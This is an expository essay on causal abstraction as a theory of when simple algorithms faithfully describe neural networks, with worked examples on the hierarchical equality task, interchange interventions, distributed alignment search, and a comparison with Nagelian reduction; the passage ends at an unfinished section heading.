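# Causal Abstraction and the Standing of High-Level Explanations of Neural Networks

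## Causal models, neural networks and the question about explanation

Causal abstraction is a mathematical theory of when a simple causal model faithfully summarizes a more complicated one. Scientists have applied it to weather patterns, human brains and artificial neural networks. For neural networks, the complicated model is the network, which may contain billions of numbers, and the simple model is usually an algorithm short enough for a person to follow. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that looks for intelligible algorithms inside trained networks, change both models in matching ways and check whether the results still agree. If the results agree, the researchers conclude that the network implements the algorithm, but it is less clear what kind of explanation this gives them.

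### A task and a network that solves it

The hierarchical equality task, which recurs throughout this literature, presents two pairs of objects. The right answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if exactly one matches. For example, the answer is "yes" for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), and "no" for (A, B, C, C). The psychologist David Premack introduced a version of the task in 1983. Because it calls for a judgment about a relation between relations, psychologists have used it to test for abstract thought in animals and small children. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) reports that humans and chimpanzees pass, while pigeons and other primates so far have not. Children can do it from about the age of two, but only with some symbolic help.

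Some researchers thought the task needed a symbolic architecture and lay beyond neural networks. That turned out to be wrong: Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, trained a small network that solves it without error, even on objects absent from the training data. For a computer the objects are just lists of numbers. In the version that *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) uses, each object x1 to x4 is a list of four numbers between −0.5 and 0.5, and the task is to compute

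((x1 == x2) == (x3 == x4)),

where "==" yields true if its two sides are equal and false if they are not.

A neural network is a large calculation arranged in layers of units. For a given input, each unit holds one number, its activation. To get that number, the computer multiplies each activation in the previous layer by a weight, a number that belongs to the connection between the two units, and adds up the products, usually with a constant. It then applies a simple non-linear function to the sum, often ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged. The activations change with the input, but the weights change only during training, the automatic process that adjusts them until the outputs are right.

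Geiger, Harding and Icard built a network for the task by hand, small enough to follow with a pencil. It has thirteen units. With 0 and 1 standing for two kinds of object, it works like this:

- First layer: h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4), h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3).
- Second layer: k1 = ReLU(h1 + h2 − h3 − h4), k2 = ReLU(h3 + h4 − h1 − h2), k3 = h1 + h2, k4 = h3 + h4.
- Output: y = ReLU(k1 + k2 − 0.99·k3 − 0.99·k4). The answer is "yes" if y is 0 and "no" if y is above 0.

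(The paper prints the last two weights as plain 0.99. With that sign the network would get the input 1, 0, 1, 0 wrong, and the formula for a larger network in *Causal Abstraction*, by Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), has the missing minus.) Four inputs show the pattern:

| Input | First layer | Second layer | y | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | yes |
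| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | no |
| 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no |

### Three explanations of one answer

Suppose someone asks why this network answered "no" to 1, 0, 1, 1.

A first reply cites only the network's behavior, its pattern of inputs and outputs. The network answers "no" whenever exactly one pair matches, and here only the second pair does. This reply is true and covers all sixteen possible inputs, but it leaves out everything that happens between input and output.

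Someone else might say that the network computes whether the left pair matches (it does not) and whether the right pair matches (it does), then compares the two results, which differ. This explanation is at what the vision scientist David Marr called the algorithmic level.

One can instead go through the activations and weights. The first unit of the first layer is 1 and its three neighbors are 0, so k1 and k3 are both 1. Then 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which is above zero.

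The arithmetic is manageable with thirteen units, but much less so in a trained network. If each object is a list of four numbers, a single layer of sixteen units needs 256 weights, and Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues remark that looking at the weights of a network trained on this task gives no insight into whether it runs the pair-comparing algorithm. This problem is far worse for language models. One could in principle write such a model as a single giant mathematical function, but Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, regard that description as useless on its own for explaining what the model does in a particular context. They use the term "Re-description Fallacy" for attempts to settle a dispute about mechanisms by pointing out that it is all matrix multiplication. A post from the Stanford AI Lab adds that walking through the operations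 does not answer the practical questions that lead people to seek explanations, such as whether a model treats all groups fairly or is safe to deploy.

The algorithm is easier to understand, but it is the only one of the three replies that is a conjecture. Anyone can check the behavior by running the network, and the arithmetic is what the computer does. The algorithm could be wrong even if it fits the behavior, because different algorithms can produce the same behavior. When the objects are only 0s and 1s, a program could count the 1s and answer "yes" if the total is even. It would agree with the pair-comparing algorithm on all sixteen inputs without comparing any pairs. A program that compared the first object with the third and the second with the fourth would also give the same answers. For their trained network, Geiger, Wu and colleagues considered two other algorithms that solve the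 task perfectly. One stores only whether the left pair matches, the other stores only the identity of the first object, and both leave the rest of the computation to the final step. Choosing between such algorithms requires changing something inside the network.

### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from the values of other variables. The pair-comparing algorithm becomes a causal model once one writes it as a small circuit with seven variables. Four of them, A1 to A4, are the inputs. The other three have the same function, XNOR, which gives 1 when its two inputs are equal and 0 when they are not:

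- B1 = XNOR(A1, A2)
- B2 = XNOR(A3, A4)
- C = XNOR(B1, B2)

B1 represents whether the left pair matches, B2 represents whether the right pair matches, and C is the answer. No other variable feeds into A1 to A4, so one runs the model by setting them to the input values and then computing B1, B2 and then C. The input 1, 0, 1, 1 gives B1 = 0, B2 = 1 and C = 0, which means "no".

An intervention replaces a variable's function and lets the rest of the model run. The simplest kind fixes the variable to a chosen value. On the input 1, 0, 1, 0, for example, B1 and B2 are both 0, so C is 1. If an intervention holds B2 at 1, B1 is still 0, so C drops to 0 and the answer flips from "yes" to "no". A3 and A4 still differ, but B2 no longer depends on them, and the circuit is in a state that no input could have produced. An intervention can also give the variable a different function. If B2 computes AND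 instead of XNOR, the input 1, 1, 0, 0 makes B2 0 instead of 1, and the answer flips again.

Interventions can distinguish algorithms that have the same input-output behavior. The program that counts 1s has no variable for "the right pair matches", so nothing in it corresponds to holding B2 at 1.

A neural network is also a causal model. In the hand-built network, the variables are the thirteen units, and the weights determine their functions. The choice of variables is partly up to the researcher. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) uses a notation that covers both symbolic programs and networks, and it allows a whole layer to count as one variable. Even behavior alone can be described as a causal model with just two variables, an input that causes an output. Researchers intervene on a network by overwriting an activation while the network is running. They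 can do this to any unit with perfect precision, which nobody can do to a brain or an economy.

The network is the low-level model here and the circuit is the high-level model, and interventions on the two can be compared. On the input 1, 0, 1, 0, the hand-built network sets h3 to 1. Overwriting h3 with 0 makes the first layer 1, 0, 0, 0 and the output 0.01, so the answer changes from "yes" to "no". Holding B2 at 1 changed the circuit's answer in the same way. One match proves very little, because the formal definition of abstraction requires a match for every intervention in a stated class. In practice, researchers test many such interventions. Geiger, Wu and colleagues ran these tests on networks trained on the task and, after rotating a layer's activations into new coordinates, reported 100 percent agreement with the pair-comparing algorithm. They concluded that the network and the algorithm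 differ only in implementation.

### Explanation and what would have been different

The link between interventions and explanation comes from the philosopher James Woodward, whose position philosophers call interventionism. On his account, explaining an outcome means showing how it would have changed if the conditions behind it had been different. A good explanation answers a range of what Woodward (1997) calls "what if things had been different" questions, showing what the alternatives to the outcome were and what determines which one occurs. His book *Making Things Happen* (2003) is the fullest statement of the view. According to the review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, its central claim is that the possibility of intervention is essential to both causation and explanation.

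Two qualifications matter for networks. First, Hitchcock and Woodward require that an intervention affect the outcome only through the variables that the explanation cites. A test of whether B2 makes a difference to C must not also flip A1, because A1 affects C by another route. Second, the intervention need not be one that anybody can carry out. Woodward (2000) requires only that the explanation correctly describe what would happen if someone did.

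By this standard, all three replies about 1, 0, 1, 1 explain something. The input-output pattern covers changes to the input. The circuit also covers changes to B1 and B2. The weights and activations cover much more, including things the circuit has no variable for. For example, if the last two weights had been −1.01 instead of −0.99, the network would have output "yes" for every input. But any value above −1 and up to 0 would have left all sixteen outputs unchanged, so the exact value of −0.99 makes no difference to why this input got a "no".

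Philosophers have long disagreed about how much of this detail an explanation needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes two well-known positions. Carl Craver considers the original Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse a sketch of a mechanism, not yet a full explanation, because it includes channels opening and closing in the cell membrane but gives no molecular account of how they do so. Michael Strevens starts with the complete physical account and removes whatever the outcome did not depend on. For example, an explanation of why a window broke would leave out the exact pattern of the cracks.

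Such disputes are about autonomy. A high-level explanation is autonomous if it needs no low-level detail to be correct and complete for its purpose. For example, the circuit may be enough to explain why the network answered "no", but it is not enough for an engineer who wants to know how far the weights can safely be rounded.

Interventionism alone does not settle how good a high-level explanation is. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, grants that interventionism shows high-level variables to be causally relevant, so explanations that cite them are not completely mistaken. But she finds that its early formulations do not show that such explanations are ever better than fine-grained physical ones.

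### Reduce, vindicate or license

Suppose that the circuit passes every test against a trained network. There are three main answers to what the researchers have then shown.

The first is that they have reduced the high-level explanation, meaning they have derived it from the low-level one. Everything the circuit implies about the network follows from the weights and a statement of which activation patterns count as B1 = 1 or B2 = 0, so the circuit is convenient but adds no further facts.

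On the second answer, passing the test shows that the circuit explanation is correct and has autonomy, meaning that it is explanatory in its own right. B1 and B2 make a real difference to the output, and citing them may explain a "no" better than the arithmetic does, because it leaves out what did not matter.

The third claim, which is more cautious, is that a passed test licenses the circuit, meaning that researchers can use it for stated purposes, such as predicting the network's answers or steering them with the kinds of interventions they tested. On this view, the test supports neither of the other two claims, and the license may not extend to new kinds of inputs or interventions.

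Reduction and vindication may be compatible, since deriving a claim from better-established ones is a common way of showing that it is true. They differ over autonomy. People who accept the whole derivation can still disagree about whether the circuit would explain the network's answers just as well if nobody had worked out the derivation, or whether it gets all its explanatory force from the derivation.

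## How an abstraction is defined and tested in a network

Holding B2 at 1 in the circuit had the same effect on the answer as overwriting h3 with 0 in the hand-built network. To use such agreement as a test, researchers need to define which interventions on the network correspond to which interventions on the circuit, and what counts as agreement.

### Exact transformation

Call the low-level model L and the high-level model H. The definition uses two functions. The abstraction map τ (tau) takes a state of L, meaning a value for every variable in it, to a state of H. The other function, ω (omega), takes interventions on L to interventions on H. If i is an intervention on L, then L_i is the model after the intervention, and Run(L_i) is the state one gets by running it. H is an exact transformation of L if

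τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. In words: intervene on the network, let it run and translate the resulting state upward, and you get the same state as if you had translated the intervention first and then run the circuit. Feeding in an ordinary input counts as an intervention too, since it fixes the input variables. So the two models have to agree about what does happen as well as about what would happen.

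Rubenstein and colleagues introduced this definition in 2017 for interventions that replace a variable's function entirely. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues extended it to interventions that change the function but keep part of it, which matters for trained networks. "Exact abstraction" is another name for this relation when H is the simpler model.

The map τ may leave some network states untranslated, and ω may skip some interventions. But every state of H, and every intervention on H in the stated class, must have at least one counterpart in L, so nobody can get a match by leaving out parts of the circuit that don't fit. If an intervention that ω covers puts the network into a state that τ cannot translate, the equation counts as false. Exact transformations can also be chained. If assembly code is an exact transformation of the hardware, and a program is an exact transformation of the assembly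 code, then the program is an exact transformation of the hardware.

### Constructive abstraction

The equation alone allows τ to compute each high-level variable from the state of the entire network. Constructive abstraction rules this out by assigning each high-level variable its own set of low-level variables, with no overlap between sets. A separate map for each set turns its values into values of the high-level variable. The abstraction ignores low-level variables that belong to no set. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues trace the idea back at least to a 1994 paper by Iwasaki and Simon, and list Beckers and Halpern (2019) among those who first stated it explicitly.

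For the hand-built network, Geiger, Harding and Icard use these sets and maps:

| Circuit variable | Network units | Map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A1 to A4 | x1 to x4, one each | the same value |
| B1 | h1 and h2 | 1 if they are equal, otherwise 0 |
| B2 | h3 and h4 | 1 if they are equal, otherwise 0 |
| C | y | 1 if y is at most 0, otherwise 0 |
| (none) | k1 to k4 | dropped |

A little algebra shows that this works. Let d1 = x1 − x2 and d2 = x3 − x4. One of h1 and h2 is always zero and the other is the size of the difference, so h1 + h2 = |d1|, and likewise h3 + h4 = |d2|. The sum k1 + k2 is then the gap between these two sizes, and the number that goes into the last ReLU is

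| |d1| − |d2| | − 0.99(|d1| + |d2|).

When the objects are 0s and 1s, this value is 0 if both pairs match, 0.01 if exactly one does, and −1.98 if neither does. The ReLU's output is positive only for 0.01, so C is 0 if and only if exactly one pair matches.

The network's output depends on the first layer only through the sums h1 + h2 and h3 + h4. When the inputs are 0s and 1s, the pair (h1, h2) can be (0, 0), (1, 0) or (0, 1), so its sum is 0 when B1 is 1, and 1 when B1 is 0. If an experimenter intervenes by setting either pair to one of these values, the result is one of the cases already worked out for ordinary inputs. The circuit is therefore a constructive abstraction of the network on these inputs, though not on every possible input.

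The map for B1 fails if h1 and h2 are both forced to 1 while h3 and h4 stay at 0. Because h1 and h2 are equal, the map as written gives B1 = 1, and the circuit's answer is "yes". But the network computes 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which means "no". No input can produce this state, because x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 cannot both be positive. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore define the maps for intermediate variables only on values that some input produces, so the abstraction does not cover other values.

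ω also does not cover every intervention on a single unit. Fixing h3 at 0 has no translation, because whether the right pair then counts as matching depends on h4. In the earlier example, h4 was already 0, so overwriting h3 had the same effect as setting the whole pair to (0, 0).

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues also show that any such scheme breaks down into three operations. In this example, the first removes k1 to k4 and connects the first layer directly to the output. The second combines h1 and h2 into one variable and h3 and h4 into another. The third merges values that the network does not distinguish, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1). If (1, 0) were merged with (0, 0), the abstraction would fail, because the network treats those two states differently and the new variable would no longer determine the answer.

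The high-level model can have far fewer connections than the network. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, point out that a dependence between two groups of units need not exist between the variables that summarize them. Every unit in a layer of a trained network may depend on all four objects, but B1 can depend on only two of them if the other two never change the value that the units represent.

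### Abstraction under translation

The designers of the hand-built network gave each pair of objects its own units. Training seldom produces anything so neat. Geiger, Wu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a tiny network that computes "p and q", with 1 for true and 0 for false. It has two hidden units:

- H1 = 0.94p − 0.34q
- H2 = 0.34p + 0.94q
- Output: H1 + H2 − 1.8, where a positive number means "true".

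The numbers 0.94 and 0.34 are the cosine and sine of 20 degrees. Only p = q = 1 gives a positive output, about 0.08, so the network classifies every input correctly. To test the hypothesis that H1 stores p and H2 stores q, we can run the network on p = 0, q = 1 and replace H1 with 0.60, its value when both inputs are 1. If the hypothesis were right, the network would now output "true", but it computes 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which means "false".

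H1 and H2 do not match p and q individually, but the match is perfect after a rotation. Rotating the pair (H1, H2) back by 20 degrees gives exactly p and q. Replacing the first rotated coordinate with its value from the other run and rotating forward again gives 0.60 and 1.28, and the output is 0.08, or "true".

A rotation is an example of a translation, which re-describes the low-level model using an invertible function called an alignment map. Because the map is invertible, no information is lost, and the translated model is always an exact transformation of the original. An intervention on one new coordinate can look complicated in the original model, since it changes both H1 and H2 by amounts that depend on their previous values. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues require such interventions to behave like ordinary ones in two respects. Interventions on different variables must give the same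 result in either order, and a second intervention on the same variable must override the first. Setting the digits of a whole number meets both requirements. Changing the tens digit of 347 to 9 gives 397 and leaves the other digits alone, so one can treat the digits as separate variables even if the computer stores only a single number.

A high-level model H is an abstraction under translation of a low-level model L if some alignment map from an agreed class turns L into a model of which H is a constructive abstraction. Geiger, Harding and Icard propose this as the definition of how a system implements a computation.

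Whether one circuit counts as an abstraction of another depends heavily on the agreed class of maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a second circuit for the equality task that stores whether the left pair matches (D1) and the final answer (D2), but has no variable for the right pair. Since XNOR(D1, D2) always equals B2, an invertible map turns this circuit into the pair-comparing one. But holding B1 at 0 in this circuit requires both fixing D1 at 0 and rewriting D2 to give 1 when the third and fourth objects differ. It is hard to say whether such a circuit compares the right pair before computing the answer, and harder still when the class includes arbitrary non-linear maps.

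### Interchange interventions and how to score them

The definitions quantify over every intervention in a class, but in experiments researchers mostly use interchange interventions, which fix a variable to the value it takes on another input. This keeps the network's units at values they actually take, even if the combination is new.

In one example, the base input is 1, 1, 0, 1, the source input is 1, 0, 0, 0, and the swapped variable is B1. In the circuit, the base gives B1 = 1 and B2 = 0, so the answer is "no". The source gives B1 = 0, and swapping that value in makes B1 and B2 both 0, so the answer becomes "yes". In the network, the base gives a first layer of 0, 0, 0, 1 and an output of 0.01, which is also "no". The source sets (h1, h2) to (1, 0). After the swap, the first layer is 1, 0, 0, 1, the sum before the last ReLU is −1.98, and the answer is "yes".

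The network answers "no" when given the source input alone, so the swap did not just copy that answer across. The result also counts against the hypothesis that h1 and h2 together store whether the first object matches the third. Those objects do not match in either input, so under that hypothesis the swap should have changed nothing.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such tests that come out right. For n tested pairs of a base b and a source s,

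IIA = (1/n) · Σ 1[τ(L(b, s)) = H(b, s)],

where L(b, s) is the network's output on b after the swap from s, H(b, s) is the high-level model's output after the matching swap, and the term 1[…] is 1 if the equation inside holds and 0 if it does not. If base and source are always the same input, the swap does nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary accuracy. The formula compares outputs only, and the score depends on which pairs the researchers sample. It also needs a baseline. If half of the swaps ought to flip a yes-or-no answer, swapping units that have no effect at all will still score 50 percent on a network that does the task perfectly.

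Probing, an older technique, trains a small classifier to read a quantity from the activations. A probe can succeed even when the network never uses that quantity. Geiger, Lu and colleagues give the example of a network that adds three numbers x, y and z. One unit holds x + y, another holds x + y + z, and a third holds z, but the output depends only on the second. A probe finds x + y perfectly in the first unit, but an interchange intervention on that unit doesn't change the output.

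### The 2021 language study

Geiger, Lu and colleagues applied the method to natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. They used artificial sentences full of quantifiers and negations. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". They trained BERT, a pre-trained language model, and a BiLSTM, a simpler recurrent network that started from random weights. On a deliberately hard test set, BERT got 88.50 percent right and the BiLSTM got 46.32 percent.

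The high-level model was a tree that computed the relation between the two nouns, combined it with the relation between the adjectives to get a relation between noun phrases, and continued up to the whole sentence. The researchers tested the tree's 14 intermediate steps separately. For each step, they wrote a reduced model with that step as its only intermediate variable, then looked for a place in the network that played the same role. They took 1,000 examples that the network had classified correctly and tried all one million ordered pairs as base and source.

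The test was to find the largest subset of examples in which every swap, in both directions, gave the predicted result, rather than to compute an average score. At least one of those swaps had to be expected to change the answer. BERT had a sizable subset for almost every step in the tree, while the BiLSTM's subsets were much smaller. The relation between the object noun phrases, for instance, matched best at a single position in BERT's fourth layer, although probes detected it at almost every location tested.

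This was good evidence that BERT computed some of these relations on some inputs. The result is less surprising given that the training data also included pairs of phrases with their correct relations, so the networks were trained directly on the intermediate steps. Without these extra examples, BERT's accuracy fell to 54.51 percent. However, the BiLSTM was trained on the same examples and showed little of the structure.

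### Distributed alignment search

The 2021 method tried candidate locations one after another and always swapped whole groups of units. The "p and q" network shows how that can miss a perfect match. Geiger, Wu and colleagues replaced the search with distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a rotation:

1. Train the network on its task, then freeze its weights. Write down the high-level model.
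2. Pick a layer, and decide how many rotated dimensions each high-level variable gets.
3. Sample base and source inputs, and use the high-level model to compute the answer that each swap should produce.
4. Run the network on both inputs and rotate the layer's activations. Replace the chosen dimensions of the base with those of the source, rotate back, and let the rest of the network run.
5. Compare the network's output with the answer from step 3, and adjust the rotation by gradient descent, which changes it a little at a time in whatever direction reduces the error. Repeat steps 3 to 5 many times.
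6. Measure IIA on pairs that the search has not used.

The search changes only the rotation, so the researcher still has to make the choices in step 2 and usually tries several. DAS took about eight minutes on the equality task, according to the paper's runtime comparison. Trying every way of picking 16 units out of 32 would take some 600 million seconds, or about 19 years.

### What the search found on the equality task

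The trained network had three layers and had learned the task from 1.92 million examples. For each candidate algorithm, Geiger, Wu and colleagues then generated 640,000 swaps to learn the rotation and another 19,200 for testing. The scores below are for the first layer, on the training swaps, and are the best that each method reached:

| Variables in the high-level model | DAS | Search over groups of units | Units closest to the learned rotation |
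| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both pair relations | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Left pair relation only | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Identity of the first object | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

The DAS scores are the best of three runs. They were measured on the training swaps, which is not ideal, but a rotation of 16 dimensions has only 120 adjustable angles, far too few to memorize 640,000 answers. The perfect score came from a layer of 16 units, with eight rotated dimensions for each relation. Even one dimension per relation gave 0.88. In the second layer, the best score for both relations was 0.67, and in the third it was close to chance. Perhaps the network has already combined the two relations by then.

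Geiger, Harding and Icard fairly describe the outcome as a failure to find a direct constructive abstraction, followed by success with a modest translation. But the failure is less firmly established than the success. The search over groups covered only runs of neighboring units, even though the order of units within a layer is arbitrary. It also did not find the alignment that scored 0.73, which the researchers got by rounding the learned rotation to the nearest arrangement of whole units. A better grouping might therefore exist, though nothing in the results suggests a perfect one.

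Geiger, Wu and colleagues also tested whether the dimensions that seemed to hold "the left pair matches" really held the identity of an object, by learning a second rotation inside those dimensions. IIA stayed at about 0.51, so they concluded that the network encodes the relation itself. The same check had a different result for a BERT model that they had trained on simpler inference problems, such as whether "a man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails "a man is talking to someone in a car". DAS found a perfect match with one variable for negation and another for whether the first word entails the second. But the dimensions for the word relation split almost perfectly into representations of the individual words, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The network had stored the two words separately, and later layers could compute the relation from them. The perfect IIA therefore had not shown whether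 the network stored the relation itself or only the information needed to compute it.

For the other check, they ran DAS on untrained networks, which get the equality task right only half the time. In small networks DAS could not raise IIA above chance, which they took as a sign that it does not invent behavior. IIA did rise when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because a big random layer contains many directions and some happen to push the output the right way. This is a reason to run the same control whenever the layer is wide.

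### Practice by 2025

In the 2025 Journal of Machine Learning Research version of *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describe most of the common interpretability methods in the theory's terms. Activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another, is the same operation as an interchange intervention. Sparse autoencoders, which learn a new set of features from a network's activations, count as a way to look for a translation before anyone has proposed an algorithm.

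Researchers had also moved from toy tasks to pre-trained language models. Geiger, Harding and Icard list work on arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, grammar and judgments of truth. Nearly all of it assumes that linear maps such as rotations are enough to find the relevant variables. Neuroscientists often make a similar assumption when they fit models to brain recordings. The usual reason is that the next stage of the system can easily use information that a linear map can extract. Some small networks do have non-linear representations, including recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences and encoded a symbol's position by the size of its activation pattern. But as of 2025, Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pre-trained large language model. It is hard to know how much weight to give that, because nearly everyone had been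 searching with linear maps.

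## The view that an abstraction reduces the high-level explanation

If researchers have reduced the circuit to the network, they could in principle deduce the circuit from the network. The philosopher Ernest Nagel gave the classic account of such deductions in *The Structure of Science* (1961), with physics as his main example.

### Nagel's model

For Nagel, a reduction explains the laws of one theory by deducing them from the laws of another. This is straightforward when the two theories share a vocabulary, as Galileo's law of falling bodies and Newton's mechanics do. It is harder for gases, because thermodynamics relates a gas's temperature, pressure and volume, while mechanics describes the motions of molecules, and no single molecule has a temperature. *The Material Mind*, a book about whether neuroscience can explain psychology, describes the logical obstacle Nagel saw here. A conclusion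 cannot contain a term that appears nowhere in the premises, so laws about molecules alone imply nothing about temperature.

Nagel's solution was to add premises that link the missing terms to terms of the reducing theory. He called this condition connectability. The other condition, derivability, is that the old laws follow once these premises, now usually called bridge laws, are in place. For an ideal gas of N molecules with mean kinetic energy E, mechanics gives

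pV = (2/3)·N·E,

where p is pressure and V is volume. The bridge law is E = (3/2)·kT, where T is the absolute temperature and k is a constant. Substituting it gives pV = NkT, the ideal gas law.

Few scientific reductions go so smoothly, because the new theory usually corrects the old one. Kepler's third law states that the cube of a planet's mean distance from the Sun, divided by the square of its orbital period, is the same for every planet. Newton's theory implies that this ratio is proportional to the combined mass of the Sun and the planet, so it varies slightly between planets. Jupiter, the heaviest planet, has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so Kepler's law is off by about 0.1 percent in its case. In 1967 Kenneth Schaffner proposed that scientists in such cases deduce a corrected version of the old theory, which must closely resemble the original and make very similar predictions.

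Dizadji-Bahmani, Frigg and Hartmann (2010), in *Who's Afraid of Nagelian Reduction?*, defend a generalized version of the Nagel–Schaffner model. They argue that the supposed difficulties with Nagel's account either disappear on inspection or are substantive philosophical questions that do not refute it. According to Tešić, in *Confirmation and the Generalized Nagel-Schaffner Model of Reduction*, they have also argued that when one theory is reduced to another, evidence for either theory also supports the other.

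### Deriving the circuit from the network

Reductionists argue that an abstraction map serves as a bridge law. The network's equations contain the variables x1, h1 and y, while the circuit's equations contain A1, B1 and C. Neither set alone implies anything about the other, but the circuit's equations follow from the network's equations and the map together. The hand-built network is small enough that one can write out the whole deduction.

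The premises from the network are:

- W1. h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2) and h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1). The units h3 and h4 depend on x3 and x4 in the same way.
- W2. y = ReLU(|s1 − s2| − 0.99(s1 + s2)), where s1 = h1 + h2 and s2 = h3 + h4. This combines the second layer and the output.

The premises from the map are:

- M1. A1 to A4 have the same values as x1 to x4.
- M2. B1 is 1 if h1 = h2, and otherwise 0. B2 depends on h3 and h4 in the same way.
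- M3. C is 1 if y = 0, and 0 if y is above 0.

Another premise, D, restricts the domain so that every input is 0 or 1 and the pairs (h1, h2) and (h3, h4) take only values that some such input produces.

The deduction then has six steps:

1. If x1 = x2, W1 makes h1 and h2 both 0, so B1 is 1 by M2.
2. If x1 and x2 differ, W1 makes one of h1 and h2 positive and the other 0, so B1 is 0.
3. By M1, B1 is therefore 1 exactly when A1 = A2, which is the circuit's equation B1 = XNOR(A1, A2). The equation for B2 follows in the same way.
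4. By D and M2, s1 is 0 when B1 is 1, and s1 is 1 when B1 is 0. The same goes for s2 and B2.
5. If B1 = B2, then s1 = s2. The number inside the ReLU in W2 is 0 or −1.98, so y is 0 and C is 1.
6. If B1 and B2 differ, one sum is 1 and the other is 0. Then y is 0.01 and C is 0. So C = XNOR(B1, B2).

Steps 4 to 6 do not use W1, so the equation for C still follows when an experimenter overrides W1 and sets h1 and h2 by hand, within the limits of D.

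Steps 1 to 3 work for any numbers, but the last three need D. Without D, W1 and W2 imply that the network answers "no" whenever the larger of the two differences, |x1 − x2| and |x3 − x4|, is more than 199 times the smaller. On the input 1, 0, 0.001, 0, neither pair matches, so the right answer is "yes", but the network answers "no". For arbitrary numbers, one can derive only a corrected circuit, which replaces the second comparison with this rule. The original circuit is the special case in which every difference is 0 or 1. This is Schaffner's pattern on a small scale, and it resembles what interpretability researchers call an approximate abstraction.

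The reductionist can also use a recipe from Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues that constructs the high-level equations from a network and a map, so nobody has to guess the circuit first. But the result is not always a correct abstraction, because the map may merge states that the network treats differently, such as (1, 0) and (0, 0). The reductionist therefore has to show that the map preserves the distinctions on which the network's behavior depends.

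### One-way maps

The link between energy and temperature can be a biconditional, meaning that a gas has a certain temperature if and only if its molecules have the corresponding mean energy. It can also be a weaker, one-way conditional, meaning only that having this energy is enough for having this temperature. The weaker form allows for things that have a temperature for some other reason, as radiation does. Nagel thought one-way links were enough for a reduction.

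*The Material Mind* argues that one-way links from lower-level states to higher-level ones are enough for connectability but not for derivability. Suppose that two neural states are each enough to make an animal thirsty, and that both lead to states that make it drink. It doesn't follow that thirst leads to drinking, because a third neural state might also make an animal thirsty but lead to something else. The deduction also needs a link in the other direction, from thirst to the neural states that could be producing it.

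An abstraction map goes from network states to circuit states, and it sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to B1 = 0. For a single network, the reductionist can still derive a link that holds in both directions. M2 and D together imply that B1 is 0 if and only if the pair (h1, h2) is (1, 0) or (0, 1), and step 4 depends on this biconditional. The list of states is closed, whereas Jerry Fodor's argument against reduction assumes an open-ended list of realizations across different creatures. In a trained network the list may be enormous, or a continuous region of activations, but a valid deduction does not require it to be short.

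### One network and a whole kind

An abstraction map applies to one network with one set of weights, and only on a stated domain, whereas the gas law applies to every sample of ideal gas. If researchers retrained the network from a different starting point, they would probably need a new rotation.

The reductionist can answer that physicists also use particular facts when they derive laws. For example, they derive Kepler's elliptical orbits from Newton's theory by treating the Sun and a planet as points and assuming that no other body pulls on the planet. For a neural network, the general theory is the arithmetic that every ReLU network follows, and the weights are the particular facts. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim similarly allowed for "local" reductions of psychology, one species at a time.

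However, Esfeld, Sachse and Soom (2011) argue in *Marrying the Merits of Nagelian Reduction and Functional Reduction* that the version of local reduction defended by David Lewis and Kim neither reduces the theory nor retains its scientific quality. They try to repair the proposal so that it does both. For the circuit, the main risk is a loss of generality. If a child solves the equality task by comparing pairs of shapes and faces, Geiger, Harding and Icard would expect the same algorithm to work when arrows replace the faces. The six-step deduction shows that the circuit is true of this network on this domain, but it implies nothing about arrows, children or any other network. This is much less than psychologists want from a theory of how the task is solved.

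The same authors find it hard to see what more one could demand of an explanation of one precisely specified behavior in one artifact at one time. They add that researchers almost never want to explain something so narrow.

### Interventions

Nagel's bridge laws link states, such as a mean energy and a temperature. The definition of exact abstraction also requires ω, the map on interventions. If ω is an extra assumption, an abstraction contains more than a set of bridge laws.

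In a constructive abstraction, the map on states already determines the map on interventions, as Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show, so the second map is not an extra assumption. For example, holding (h1, h2) at (1, 0) allows exactly those network states that translate into circuit states with B1 = 0, so it corresponds to holding B1 at 0. When the translation is a rotation or any other invertible map, the alignment map likewise fixes how interventions correspond. Only the general definition of exact transformation leaves the two maps separate, so a reductionist does better to defend the constructive version.

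Reduced laws also often cover interventions. The gas law implies that halving the volume at a constant temperature would double the pressure, and physicists derive this along with the rest of the law. The difference is mostly procedural, because causal abstraction requires researchers to list the interventions and get every one right.

### Identity, discovery or stipulation

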